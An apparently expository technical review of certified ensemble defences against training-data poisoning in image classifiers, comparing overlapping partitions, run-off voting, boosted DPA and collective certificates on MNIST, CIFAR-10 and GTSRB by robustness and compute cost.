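The run-off gains about as much on FA's voters as on DPA's, so the refinements are largely complementary. Their largest gains come at different budgets, though, so adding them would overstate the combined gain. Overlap helps most at small and middle budgets and can do worse than DPA at large ones. On MNIST with a budget of 500, Rezaei and colleagues report 31.97% for FA and 32.42% for DPA. The run-off helps most at large budgets and can hurt slightly at small ones.

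### Why the two peak at different budgets

Most of this pattern follows from the certificates. Consider an idealised image on which a share $p$ of the voters choose the correct class. The other voters all rank the correct class second, and their votes are spread so thinly over many classes that no rival has a noticeable share.

A plurality vote over disjoint subsets gives a radius of about $kp/2$. With overlap, the radius can reach at most $kp/(1+p)$, which is the earlier ceiling with $m = p$.

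In run-off voting, nearly every voter backs the correct class in the second round, so beating it there takes about $k/2$ poisons. The attacker can instead keep it out of the second round by lifting two rivals above it in the first. The correct class leads each rival by about $kp$ votes, and one poison lowers the sum of the two leads by at most 3, so this takes about $2kp/3$ poisons. The radius is the smaller of the two numbers.

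With both overlap and the run-off, a bucket whose votes split in the same proportions as the whole ensemble's has a two-rival power of $d(1 + 2p)$. The sum of the gaps is $2kpd$, so the ceiling is $2kp/(1+2p)$, again capped at $k/2$. The table shows the results for $k = 250$, ignoring ties.

| Share of votes for the correct class | Plurality, disjoint subsets | Overlap (ceiling) | Run-off, disjoint subsets | Overlap and run-off (ceiling) |
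|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 41 | 33 | 71 |
| 40% | 50 | 71 | 66 | 111 |
| 60% | 75 | 93 | 100 | 125 |
| 80% | 100 | 111 | 125 | 125 |

Overlap is ahead when the correct class has less than half of the votes, and the run-off is ahead when it has more. In terms of budgets, the two change places at $k/3$, which is about 17 poisons for $k = 50$ and 400 for MNIST. Real ensembles with $d = 16$ or 32 stay well below the overlap ceiling, so the run-off should draw level earlier than that. (The top row is also generous to the run-off. If only 20% of voters recognise an image, the other 80% are unlikely to agree that the correct class is their second choice.)

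The MNIST result at a budget of 500 fits this account. DPA certifies 500 poisons only if the margin is at least $1{,}000/1{,}200$, so at least 83.3% of the voters must back the winner. At $d = 16$ there are 19,200 buckets, each used by sixteen voters. If we treat each bucket's voters as independent draws, all sixteen back the winner in about 5.4% of the buckets, or roughly 1,040. The attacker needs 500 buckets and can take them all from this group, so each poisoned bucket affects sixteen voters for the winner. Overlap then gives the same radius as DPA, and the 0.45-point gap between the two ensembles would come from differences between the trained voters.

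At a budget of 500, a digit that 80% of the voters classify correctly fails the plurality condition, however the others vote. The run-off may still certify it if the other 20% scatter their votes and most of them rank the correct digit above its strongest rival, because the margin in the final round can then be large enough.

### How much could be training luck

Levine and Feizi trained DPA on all five settings in 2020, and Wang and colleagues retrained it with the same hyperparameters for their baseline. The clean accuracies of the two runs differ by 0.01 points on CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$, 0.10 on MNIST, 0.19 on CIFAR-10 with $k = 250$, and 0.34 and 0.40 on GTSRB with $k = 100$ and $k = 50$. A gain or loss of less than half a point between FA and DPA is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between the methods. Most of the small losses at low $d$ are within this range, as is the 0.45-point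 deficit on MNIST.

Chance differences between sets of voters probably affect the gain more where the certified fraction falls steeply with the budget. On GTSRB with $k = 50$ and a budget of 24, the gain is 2.56 points at $d = 8$, 1.15 at $d = 16$ and 3.34 at $d = 32$. The certificate does not explain the dip at $d = 16$, because the tie correction shrinks steadily and the bound does not loosen. But the voters at $d = 16$ happened to be the weakest of the three sets, averaging 73.09% accuracy against 73.71% and 73.92% for the other two. An error of about a point in either direction seems realistic at that budget.

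This objection does not apply to the larger gains. FA at its largest $d$ beats DPA at every listed budget in all five settings, and the comparison on the same voters shows that most of the improvement comes from the bound. The run-off is easier to assess because it recounts the scores of voters that the defender has already trained, so a comparison on one ensemble contains no retraining noise. The usefulness of the preferences of voters whose first choice was eliminated can still vary between training runs.

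### Other results on these datasets

Training the voters better can matter far more than either refinement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* kept DPA and the Network-in-Network and changed only the data augmentation, the random distortions that training applies to each image. With AutoAugment, which chooses the distortions by automatic search, CIFAR-10 voters needed only half the data to match the baseline's accuracy. The defender can then train twice as many voters without losing accuracy, so each poison controls half as large a share of the vote. Certified robustness doubled on CIFAR-10 and tripled on GTSRB. The 2022 and 2023 figures for overlap and the run-off all come from the older, less data-efficient voters, so their absolute levels understate what the schemes could certify with better training. It is harder to guess whether the gains would stay the same size, because stronger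 voters agree more, which leaves less room for overlap to help.

More recent work on the same datasets has mostly changed what the certificate covers. *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, Ooi's student thesis at Imperial College London, used all three datasets and the same network. It certified up to 14% more test samples than DPA's per-image certificate by certifying whole batches of images against a single attack. With a batch of one, the method reduces to the per-image certificate, so it does not replace the per-image figures.

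Mohgaonkar and colleagues report a much larger improvement against an attacker who can only flip labels. On CIFAR-10, their certificate covers up to 26.5% more label flips in the median than the standard partition certificate, using a hundredth as many partitions. Their certificate doesn't apply when the attacker can insert images.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies single models trained with added noise, which limits how much any one sample can influence the result. It compares them with DPA without overlap or a run-off, using 100 voters on CIFAR-10 and 100, 150 and 200 on MNIST. The MNIST baseline is weak because an ensemble of 200 voters can't certify more than 100 poisons on any image, whereas the DPA ensemble of Wang and colleagues, with 1,200 voters, certifies 92.11% of the digits at a budget of 100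 poisons.

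## What the extra voters cost and how to spend a fixed training budget

On CIFAR-10, overlap adds at most 3.87 points to the certified fraction and multiplies the training computation by 32. The run-off adds at most 4.17 points using voters the defender has already trained. Whether overlap is worthwhile depends on what else the defender could do with the same computing time.

### Counting the cost

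Training compute is easiest to measure in passes over the whole training set. In DPA, each of the $k$ voters trains on $1/k$ of the data, so one epoch for all voters processes every sample once. For example, an epoch processes 50,000 images whether it trains 250 voters on 200 images each, 50 voters on 1,000 images each, or one network on all 50,000. FA trains $kd$ voters on subsets of the same average size, so each epoch processes every sample $d$ times. With a fixed number of epochs, training compute is therefore proportional to $d$ and hardly depends on $k$.

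| Setting | Voters in DPA | Voters in FA | Images per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $k = 1{,}200$, $d = 32$ | 1,200 | 38,400 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10, $k = 50$, $d = 32$ | 50 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, $k = 250$, $d = 16$ | 250 | 4,000 | 200 |
| GTSRB, $k = 50$, $d = 32$ | 50 | 1,600 | about 780 |
| GTSRB, $k = 100$, $d = 32$ | 100 | 3,200 | about 390 |

Rezaei and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10 with $k = 250$, training on one graphics card took about 3 hours for DPA and 47.3 hours for FA with $d = 16$. Both work out to about 43 seconds per voter, so training time grows in proportion to the number of voters. Because the voters train independently, eight cards would cut the 47.3 hours to about six, but the total number of card-hours would stay the same.

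Prediction also takes $d$ times as much computation, because every voter has to evaluate every input. With $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, one prediction takes 1,600 network evaluations. In a heavily used system, prediction can take more computation in total than training did. As a rule of thumb, training on an image once takes about three times as much computation as evaluating it, so 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 take about as much as 30 million evaluations. Prediction therefore matches training after about 600,000 inputs when $k = 50$ and 120,000 when $k = 250$. These numbers don't depend on $d$, which multiplies the computation for both. Increasing $k$ adds computation to each prediction but none to training.

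Storage grows in the same way. If each voter has a million four-byte parameters, 50 voters take up 200 megabytes, 1,600 voters 6.4 gigabytes, and the 38,400 voters of the MNIST ensemble about 154 gigabytes.

Overlap also increases the computation needed to update the ensemble. Suppose a user asks a developer to delete one photograph. With DPA and $k = 50$, the developer retrains one voter, which takes 2% of the computation used to train the ensemble. With FA and $d = 32$, the developer retrains the 32 voters whose training data included the photograph. Each uses a fiftieth of the data, so retraining them takes 64% as much computation as training the whole DPA ensemble, though this is still 2% of the computation used to train the FA ensemble.

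The run-off adds none of these costs, apart from the scores that the defender has to store.

### Choosing $k$ before paying for $d$

Because $k$ doesn't affect the total training compute, the defender should choose it first. Wang and colleagues describe $k$ as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and $d$ as one between efficiency and robustness. Their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 20 poisons show how different these trade-offs are.

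| Ensemble | Training cost (DPA = 1) | Network evaluations per prediction | Certified fraction at $B = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 50$, $d = 1$ | 1 | 50 | 19.36% |
| $k = 50$, $d = 32$ | 32 | 1,600 | 19.93% |
| $k = 250$, $d = 1$ | 1 | 250 | 34.01% |
| $k = 250$, $d = 16$ | 16 | 4,000 | 37.56% |

Against 20 poisons, a defender using $k = 50$ can gain 0.57 points by training 32 times as much, or 14.65 points by cutting the data into 250 parts instead. Against 10 poisons, $k = 50$ is ahead by about two points without overlap. Linear interpolation between the published values suggests that $k = 250$ overtakes $k = 50$ at about 11 poisons without overlap and about 12 with it, so overlap barely changes which $k$ is best.

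On the traffic signs of GTSRB, the smaller $k$ stays ahead up to many more poisons. Against 15 poisons, DPA certifies 64.14% of the images with 50 voters and only 30.19% with 100. The larger ensemble catches up only at about 24 poisons, which is close to the most that 50 voters can certify against.

The benefit of a given $d$ also depends on $k$. On CIFAR-10, sixteen times as much training raises the average radius by 0.23 poisons with $k = 50$ and by 1.6 with $k = 250$.

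### Fifty voters with a run-off against 1,600 with overlap

On CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$, Rezaei and colleagues find that a run-off among DPA's 50 voters certifies more images than FA with $d = 32$ at poisoning budgets of 15 and above, using 1/32 of the training and 1/32 of the network evaluations per prediction. FA certifies more at smaller budgets.

This fits the earlier explanation of why the two refinements peak at different budgets. At a budget of 15, FA's extra 1,550 voters raise the certified fraction from 33.46% to 36.03%, so the run-off only has to add more than 2.57 points to overtake FA. At a budget of 5, it would have to add more than 3.24 points, and the run-off gains little at small budgets.

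A defender who worries about larger attacks therefore has no reason to train the extra voters that overlap requires before trying the run-off. If small attacks are the main concern, overlap has a benefit that the run-off doesn't. The run-off helps about as much with FA's voters as with DPA's, so the two can also be combined.

### Boosted DPA: the same subsets, more seeds

Overlapping partitions are one way for a defender to use $d$ times as much training. Rezaei and colleagues test a simpler one, boosted DPA (DPA\*), which splits the data into $k$ disjoint subsets as in DPA but trains $d$ networks on each subset, with a different random seed for each network. The $d$ networks average their scores for each class and together count as one voter.

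A poison falls into one subset and can corrupt all $d$ networks trained on it, but those networks together cast one vote. The attacker still controls at most one of the $k$ votes per poison, so DPA's formula and the run-off certificate apply unchanged. The defender has to fix the seeds in advance, like the single seed in DPA.

FA and boosted DPA train the same number of networks on the same amount of data each, so they need the same compute for training and prediction. Overlap tightens the bound on how much a poison can change the votes and leaves the votes roughly as they were, while boosting tries to improve the votes under the same bound. Two networks trained on the same 1,000 images with different seeds disagree on many test images, and averaging removes most of the disagreement due to chance.

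On CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$, boosting is the better purchase at a budget of 10:

| Ensemble | Training cost (DPA = 1) | Certified fraction at $B = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPA | 1 | 46.44% |
| FA, $d = 16$ | 16 | 48.85% |
| FA, $d = 32$ | 32 | 50.31% |
| Boosted DPA, $d = 16$ | 16 | 50.94% |

With the same amount of training, boosting gains 4.50 points over DPA, while overlapping partitions gain 2.41. Boosted DPA also beats the FA ensemble that takes twice as much training.

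For example, suppose an image has a gap of 20 votes among 50 voters, so its radius is 10. In the rough model used earlier, overlap with $d = 16$ raises this radius to about 11. Boosting gives the same increase if it corrects one voter, because a voter that switches from the runner-up to the winner widens the gap by 2.

With $k = 250$, overlap leads at small training budgets. At $d = 16$, it raises the number of poisons the certificate tolerates by 3.21 on average for the images that gain. Boosting would have to widen the vote gap by six or seven votes to match that. Averaging over seeds probably can't do this on many images, because many of a voter's mistakes come from having only 200 training photographs, and all the networks trained on the same photographs share those mistakes.

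So neither method dominates the other. But the comparison weakens the case for using overlap by default, because at $k = 50$ a defender can get more from the same hardware without changing the certificate.

### The 27-point gain

In their abstract, Rezaei and colleagues claim that adding a run-off to boosted DPA improves on the previous state of the art by around 12 to 27 points. That gain is several times larger than any other from overlap, run-off voting or boosting, so it deserves a closer look.

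Doubling $d$ from 16 to 32 helps most on CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$, where it raises the certified fraction of boosted DPA by about 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the budget. In every other setting, doubling $d$ barely changes the result.

Averaging over seeds can't easily produce such a jump. Averaging $d$ networks divides the variance that comes from the seed by $d$, so going from 1 network to 16 removes 15/16 of that variance. Going from 16 to 32 removes another 1/32, a thirtieth of what the first step removed. If the certified fraction rises roughly in proportion, and the first step added 4.50 points at a budget of 10, the second should add about 0.15. Going from 16 to infinitely many networks would add only about 0.3. This estimate is crude, but it would have to be too low by a factor of more than 60 to explain a jump of 10 points.

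Random variation between training runs doesn't explain it either. Independent runs of plain DPA differ by less than half a percentage point in clean accuracy, and averaging over 32 seeds should make the results even more repeatable.

The jump is about the size that better voters would produce. If every radius in the baseline ensemble doubled, the certified fraction at a budget of 20 would rise 27 points, from 19.36% to the 46.44% that the baseline reaches at a budget of 10. A different training recipe in that one run could have this effect. So could a mistake that let the networks of one voter train on different subsets, which would invalidate the certificate because one poison could then reach several voters. Both explanations are guesses. Nothing in the construction accounts for the jump, and finding the cause would require retraining this setting from scratch.

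Until then, the results at $d = 16$ are the better basis for planning. If the largest jump and the largest gain occur at the same budget, the improvement without the jump is about 6 points, not 27. That would still be a good result for boosting plus a run-off, and consistent with the other settings.

### The lethal dose of a task

Overlap, run-off voting and boosting all start from a given learner and a given amount of data. A more basic limit is how much data the learner needs. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that if the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean samples to predict accurately, then any defence that receives $N$ samples can tolerate at most $\Theta(N/n)$ poisons, where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor".

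The formal version of the conjecture concerns a single test input. Let $n$ be the smallest size of a clean training set from which some plausible learner gets this input right with at least a fixed probability $\tau$. Under the conjecture, for every plausible learner and every training set size $N$, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can change on the order of $N/n$ samples on average and reduce the probability of the right answer to that of a random guess among the classes. "Plausible" excludes learners that ignore their training data, such as one that always answers "cat" and can't be poisoned.

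The simplest case is a task of pure memorisation, with $m$ possible inputs whose labels are unrelated to each other. A learner can label an input correctly only if it has seen that input in training, so it needs on the order of $m$ samples. A training set of size $N$ contains about $N/m$ copies of each input. An attacker who changes the labels on those copies removes all the information the data held about the correct label, so no defence can recover it.

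At the other extreme, the learner can already sort the inputs perfectly into groups and only needs to learn each group's label. With $C$ classes, learning the label of a given group still takes on the order of $C$ samples, because only one sample in $C$ comes from that group. Poisoning about $N/C$ samples is enough to swap two labels throughout the data, so even in this easiest case, more classes mean a smaller lethal dose. The same paper also proves the conjecture for classes that follow Gaussian distributions of equal spread.

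For other tasks, it argues from the difficulty of telling two distributions apart. Suppose the correct answer on the test input differs between two distributions $U$ and $V$ of the training data, and let $\delta$ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Each sample adds at most $\delta$ to a learner's ability to tell them apart, so the learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ samples. An attacker can make a dataset of $N$ samples from $U$ look exactly like one from $V$ by changing $\delta N$ samples on average. The product of $1/\delta$ and $\delta N$ is $N$, as the conjecture requires.

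This supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it in general, because the first bound is only a lower bound on the number of samples needed. A task might require many more samples than any single pair of distributions implies, and then the attack derived from that pair could need far more than $N/n$ poisons.

### What the conjecture implies for the voting schemes

Suppose a defender uses DPA with the most data-efficient learner and chooses $k = N/n$, so that each voter gets $n$ samples. The share of votes for each class is then roughly the probability that a learner with $n$ samples predicts it. If the winner leads by a margin $m$, the certified radius is about

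$$\frac{km}{2} = \frac{m}{2} \cdot \frac{N}{n}.$$

This is $N/n$ times a constant, so under the conjecture no defence can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The same holds for FA.

Overlap and run-off voting can still improve the constant in front of $N/n$, which the conjecture leaves open. Reducing $n$ would probably increase the radius more, because halving $n$ doubles it, which overlap can never do.

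The conjecture also explains why one $k$ can't suit every input. A handwritten 1 is easier to learn than an 8, so its $n$ is smaller and its lethal dose larger. Easy inputs would get their largest radii from many voters with little data each, while hard ones need fewer voters with more data. A defender who fixes $k$ for the whole system therefore protects some inputs better than others.

The number of classes is only a rough guide to $k$. With 100 voters on GTSRB, each voter trains on about nine images for each of the 43 classes, which is too few. On MNIST, each of 1,200 voters trains on only about five images per class, but the ensemble reaches 95.75% accuracy because digits are much easier to tell apart than traffic signs.

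### Three times the training, spent on better voters

The AutoAugment voters in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* are an example of a smaller $n$. On GTSRB they match the baseline's accuracy with a quarter to a third of the data. They doubled certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB.

The baseline voters train for 200 epochs, while the improved voters train for 600 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on GTSRB. This requires three and five times as many image passes, not counting the work of producing the distorted images. The improved voters also use a lower initial learning rate and batches of 16 images instead of 128, which a graphics card may process less efficiently. Because all of these settings changed together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation, and some of the improvement may come from longer training with smaller batches. This matters little to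 a defender, who can use all the settings together and knows how much training they require.

Overlap helps very little at the same number of image passes. Tripling the training on CIFAR-10 corresponds to $d = 3$, where the gains and losses with $k = 250$ are within the noise of retraining. Five times the training corresponds to $d = 5$, which gains between 0.10 and 0.94 points with $k = 50$.

If 100 improved voters vote as the 50 baseline voters do, every radius doubles, and by a rough calculation the ensemble certifies about 46% of the CIFAR-10 images against 20 poisons. The baseline certifies 19.36% with $k = 50$ and 34.01% with $k = 250$. The fair comparison is with the better of the two, which gives a gain of about 12 points for three times the training. FA gains 3.55 points over the same baseline for sixteen times the training.

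The search behind one of the CIFAR-10 recipes used CIFAR-10 images. This matters for the guarantee because, in a real deployment, an attacker who had poisoned those images might have influenced the recipe and, through it, every voter. A second recipe, found on ImageNet, was about equally data-efficient, and the GTSRB voters use one found on photographs of house numbers. A defender can therefore take the recipe from an unrelated dataset with little loss.

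The defender can also change the learner. Two defences that classify an image by its nearest neighbours in the training set withstand many more poisons than DPA when the user accepts a low clean accuracy. If the conjecture is true, these defences must contain a more data-efficient learner, and *Lethal Dose Conjecture* extracts it for use in DPA. Each voter uses a fixed description of image edges to compare the test image with the training images in its own subset. It takes the majority label among the training images within a set distance, and abstains if there are none. DPA with these voters is about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defences and needs no gradient training, but its clean accuracy is low.

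Voters can also take less compute. Each voter trains on a small part of the data, so it often needs a smaller network than one designed for the full dataset. Wang and Feizi studied DPA on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and present a simple way of scaling the voters that makes training and prediction more efficient. They also use the ratio of dataset size to the number of samples the task needs, the same $N/n$ as in the conjecture, as a practical estimate of how many voters a defender can deploy without losing too much accuracy. These savings reduce the compute needed for every other option, including overlap.

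### Choosing a configuration

The defender should first pick $k$ for the attack budget and consider run-off voting, because neither adds training. The next step is a better training recipe, followed by a larger $k$ to convert the extra accuracy into a larger certified radius. Boosting and overlap are worth comparing only if the defender can do about sixteen times the baseline's training, and the defender should compare them at the chosen $k$. The defender should make all these choices on separate, trusted data, because settings tuned on the poisoned training set would let the attacker influence every voter at once.

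The budgets in the table come from CIFAR-10 and will differ for other data.

| Situation | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training, up to about 10 poisons | $k = 50$, disjoint subsets, plurality vote | The run-off can lose slightly at small budgets |
| No extra training, 15 poisons or more | $k$ around 250, disjoint subsets, run-off | Larger $k$ gains 14.65 points at a budget of 20, and the run-off helps most at large budgets |
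| Two classes | Plurality vote | The run-off gives the same result |
| Many classes | Smaller $k$, run-off on disjoint subsets | Each voter needs examples of every class, and with overlap the certificate has to check every pair of rivals |
| Three to five times the training | Better augmentation and longer training, then a larger $k$ | Roughly doubles the tolerated attack on CIFAR-10 and triples it on GTSRB |
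| Sixteen times the training or more, $k$ around 50 | Boosted DPA, with a run-off for larger budgets | Certifies 50.94% at a budget of 10, against 48.85% for overlap |
| Sixteen times the training or more, $k$ around 250, small budgets | Overlap with $d$ of at least 16 | Beats boosted DPA at equal cost |
| Heavy traffic or frequent deletions | $d = 1$ and the smallest $k$ that covers the budget | Every prediction evaluates all $kd$ networks, and every deletion retrains $d$ of them |

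## Tightening the guarantee after the voters are trained

A defender can still tighten the guarantee after training by computing it more carefully. The standard certificates assume a stronger attacker than could exist. With overlapping subsets, they count some voters twice. They also assume that the attacker can choose new poisons for each test input, although the developer trains the ensemble only once, and that a single poison is enough to control a voter.

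### Voters that two poisoned buckets share

Theorem 2 adds up the powers of the $B$ strongest buckets. In their proof, Wang and colleagues first write the damage as a sum over the voters that use at least one poisoned bucket, which counts each voter once. They then replace it with a sum over the poisoned buckets, which counts a voter twice if it uses two of them. This makes the bound easy to compute but, as Ooi points out, can also make it loose.

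Leaving out the replacement gives the exact problem. For a rival $c'$, give voter $i$ the weight

$$w_i = 1 + \mathbb{1}[i \text{ votes } c] - \mathbb{1}[i \text{ votes } c'],$$

which is 2, 1 or 0, the amount by which the attacker can shrink the gap by capturing that voter. Let $V_j$ be the set of voters that train on bucket $j$. The worst damage from $B$ poisons is

$$\max_{|Q| \le B} \; \sum_{i \,\in\, \bigcup_{j \in Q} V_j} w_i .$$

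Finding the largest change an attacker can make to the vote gap is a weighted maximum-coverage problem, which means choosing a fixed number of sets that together cover as much weight as possible. The prediction survives if this change is no larger than the vote gap for every rival. If it is larger for some rival, an attacker who fully controls the captured voters can overturn the vote, so the test is exact under that assumption.

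The earlier ring of six voters has $k = 3$ and $d = 2$, and bucket $i$ goes to voters $i$ and $i+1$. In order, the voters choose cat, cat, cat, dog, cat and deer, and cat wins ties.

| Bucket | Its two voters choose | Power in favour of dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cat, cat | 4 |
| 1 | cat, cat | 4 |
| 2 | cat, dog | 2 |
| 3 | dog, cat | 2 |
| 4 | cat, deer | 3 |
| 5 | deer, cat | 3 |

Theorem 2 bounds the damage from two poisons by $4 + 4 = 8$. But buckets 0 and 1 share voter 1, so poisoning both affects only three cat voters and does 6 points of damage. The most damaging of the fifteen pairs combines a bucket of power 4 with a separate bucket of power 3, for a total of 7.

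The correction doesn't change the radius here because a single strong bucket already exceeds the gap of 3 to dog. It can't change the radius for any six-voter ensemble of this kind, because two poisons can reach four of the six voters and decide any vote.

With sixteen voters ($k = 8$, $d = 2$), it can matter. Suppose the first three voters in the ring choose cat, and the rest alternate between another class and cat, starting with another class. Cat has nine votes, dog, deer and bird have two each, and frog has one. The gap to dog is 7. Only the two buckets inside the run of three cats have a power of 4, and the rest have at most 3. Theorem 2 bounds the damage from two poisons at 8 and certifies a radius of 1. But the two buckets with a power of 4 share a voter, so two poisons can do at most $4 + 3 = 7$ damage. Cat and dog then tie at six votes each, cat wins the tie, and the true radius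 is 2.

Maximum coverage is NP-hard in general, but an upper bound on the damage is enough for a certificate. Allowing the attacker to poison fractions of buckets turns the problem into a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly. Its optimum is never below the true damage, because every real attack is still allowed. It is also never above the sum in Theorem 2, because the captured share of a voter cannot exceed the total poisoned share of its buckets. The resulting radius is therefore valid and at least as large as the standard one. For the sixteen voters, the linear programme gives 7, the exact value.

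The possible gain grows with the budget. With $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, ten buckets picked at random reach about 293 different voters on average but are counted as 320 in the sum. Twenty buckets reach about 532 and are counted as 640. An attacker would prefer strong buckets that share few voters, so the real correction is smaller than these averages suggest. Ooi describes the new formulation as tighter even for a single input but gives no separate figure for this effect.

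### One poisoned training set, many test inputs

Wang and colleagues base their guarantee for a whole test set on their Theorem 4. The guarantee uses the same set of poisoned buckets for every input. With a budget of one poison, no two poisoned buckets can share a voter, so the calculation is exact for a worst-case attacker. The table below gives the results for CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$. I call an image breakable if some single poison could change its correct prediction. The last column follows from the other three.

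| Spreading degree $d$ | Clean accuracy | Certified fraction, $B = 1$ | Accuracy under the worst single attack | Share of breakable images that this attack breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPA) | 70.15% | 67.85% | 68.79% | 59% |
| 8 | 70.59% | 68.47% | 69.22% | 65% |
| 16 | 70.57% | 68.79% | 69.38% | 67% |
| 32 | 70.44% | 68.92% | 69.34% | 72% |

The collective calculation recovers 0.94 points with DPA but only 0.42 at $d = 32$. A DPA poison controls one voter, which may vote for the winner on one close image and a rival on the next. A poison in a bucket with 32 voters affects a broad sample of the ensemble, so if it breaks one close image, it tends to break others as well. Overlap and collective certification therefore recover some of the same loss. On MNIST the two measures agree to two decimals, because a single poison can break only about four images in ten thousand.

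### An integer programme for the whole test set

Larger budgets need the integer programme of Chen and colleagues. Their version has one variable per training sample. With Finite Aggregation, all samples in a bucket reach the same voters, so one variable per bucket is enough.

Let $a_j = 1$ if the attacker poisons bucket $j$, $b_i = 1$ if voter $i$ is captured, $z_{t,c'} = 1$ if rival $c'$ overtakes the winner on test input $t$, and $e_t = 1$ if the prediction on $t$ changes. Write $w_{t,i}(c')$ for the weight of voter $i$ on that input and $g_t(c')$ for the vote gap. The programme is

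$$\max \sum_t e_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_j \le B, \qquad b_i \le \sum_{j:\, i \in V_j} a_j,$$

$$\sum_i w_{t,i}(c')\, b_i \ge \left(g_t(c') + 1\right) z_{t,c'}, \qquad e_t \le \sum_{c'} z_{t,c'},$$

with every variable equal to 0 or 1. The variables $b_i$ do not depend on the test input, so the attacker has to capture one set of voters and use it everywhere. Since $b_i$ can't exceed 1, the programme also counts each shared voter once. With a single test input, it becomes the coverage problem above. Restricting the sum to correctly classified inputs gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

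Chen and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard, so they split the test set into groups of equal size, solve the problem for each group and add up the changed predictions. The total is a valid bound because this method allows a different attack for each group, which a real attacker can't do. The running time grows only linearly with the size of the test set, and larger groups give tighter bounds.

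The same work gives a simple upper bound on the number of poisoned samples an ensemble can withstand, whether or not its subsets overlap. An attacker who can reach more than half of the voters can change every prediction, so the bound is the smallest number of samples that together reach that many voters. Finding this number is again a coverage problem. Random subsampling has a low bound because some samples happen to land in many subsets, and the attacker can pick those.

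Their remedy, hash bagging, also builds overlapping subsets. To train 1,600 voters on about 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images each, the defender uses 32 hash functions, each of which splits the data into 50 disjoint parts. Each sample reaches 32 voters, as in Finite Aggregation with $k = 50$ and $d = 32$.

The per-input guarantee can still differ. Under Finite Aggregation's fixed spreading rule, a poison can reach one of only 1,600 possible groups of voters. Most of these groups contain some voters that don't back the winner, so the certificate can count less damage per poison. Hash bagging has $50^{32}$ possible groups, so a proof has to cover an inserted sample whose 32 hash values all point to supporters of the winner, which does the full $2d$ votes of damage.

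A collective guarantee limits how many inputs an attacker can break, but it doesn't identify which ones. It offers nothing extra to a person whose photograph is the only target. It suits a defender worried about attacks on the system's overall accuracy.

### Batches with overlapping subsets and run-offs

Chen and colleagues wrote their programme for plurality votes. Ooi's project extends the idea to run-offs, boosted DPA and overlapping subsets. For each test image $t$, the defender first computes $G_t$, the number of votes that can change without changing the prediction. For DPA, this is the ordinary certified radius, and for a run-off it is the radius from Theorem 3.4. The defender also records $R_{j,t}$, the number of poisons that voter $j$ can absorb before its own answer on the image changes. The attacker places $a_j$ poisons in subset $j$ and maximises the share of lost images:

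$$\max_{a} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\, \sum_j \mathbb{1}[a_j > R_{j,t}] > G_t \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_j = B.$$

With overlapping subsets, the number of poisons that reach a voter is the sum over its buckets.

Ooi solved the programme with Gurobi, a commercial solver, with a limit of 30 minutes per batch. If the solver reaches the limit, it still returns a valid bound. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$ and a budget of 10 poisons. The last column is the average time multiplied by the number of batches.

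| Ensemble | Certified per input | Certified in batches | Images per batch | Average time per batch | Time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 46.30% | 54.34% | 400 | 547 s | 3.8 hours |
| DPA with run-off | 48.99% | 56.24% | 400 | 143 s | 1.0 hour |
| Boosted DPA with run-off, $d = 16$ | 52.79% | 58.41% | 500 | 95 s | 0.5 hours |
| FA, $d = 16$ | 48.16% | 52.86% | 40 | 356 s | 24.7 hours |
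| FA with run-off, $d = 16$ | 50.74% | 55.61% | 40 | 263 s | 18.3 hours |

FA certifies a larger share of images than DPA when each is certified separately, but a smaller share in batches, mostly because its batches are smaller. FA has 800 voters instead of 50, so the solver can handle only 40 images at a time, and smaller batches leave the attacker more freedom. For DPA, the certified share rises from 46.30% with one image per batch to 50.50% with 100 and 54.34% with 400. Boosted DPA avoids this problem because its networks average their scores before voting, which keeps the number of voters in the programme at 50.

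The approach does not scale to larger problems. Ooi did not run overlapping subsets on MNIST, where $k = 1{,}200$ and $d = 16$ would require 19,200 voters. At a budget of 20 on CIFAR-10, the FA results come from only 100 test images, in batches of ten. The gain from 17% to 19% is therefore two images, and the standard deviation between batches is 29 percentage points.

The project's headline gain of 14 points is the difference between boosted DPA with a run-off, certified in batches (33.90% at a budget of 20), and plain DPA, certified per input (19.46%). Boosting and the run-off account for 7.97 of the 14.44 points, and the batch calculation accounts for the other 6.47.

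In the image experiments, however, Ooi sets every $R_{j,t}$ in the printed programme to zero. An attacker with ten poisons can then put each one in a different subset and capture ten voters on every image. The formula counts every image whose radius is below 10 as lost, exactly as the per-input certificate does. It can't produce any gain because, unlike the programme of Chen and colleagues, it doesn't record which voters backed the winner on which image.

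The code behind the results must therefore use the votes in a way not described in the text, and whether the gains are guaranteed depends on how it uses them. For example, counting only the captured voters that backed the winner would be unsafe with this $G_t$, because a captured deer voter also narrows the gap between cat and dog. Ooi also can't have run the constraint printed for overlapping subsets. It limits the total after spreading, where each poison counts $d$ times, so with $d = 16$ a budget of ten would not allow a single poison.

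The gains are at least plausible in size. If clean accuracy is about 70%, Ooi's results for DPA imply that the worst attack breaks 56% of the breakable images at budgets of three and five. Wang and colleagues' exact calculation gave 59% at a budget of one. Still, somebody should recompute the figures with a programme that includes the votes before a defender relies on them.

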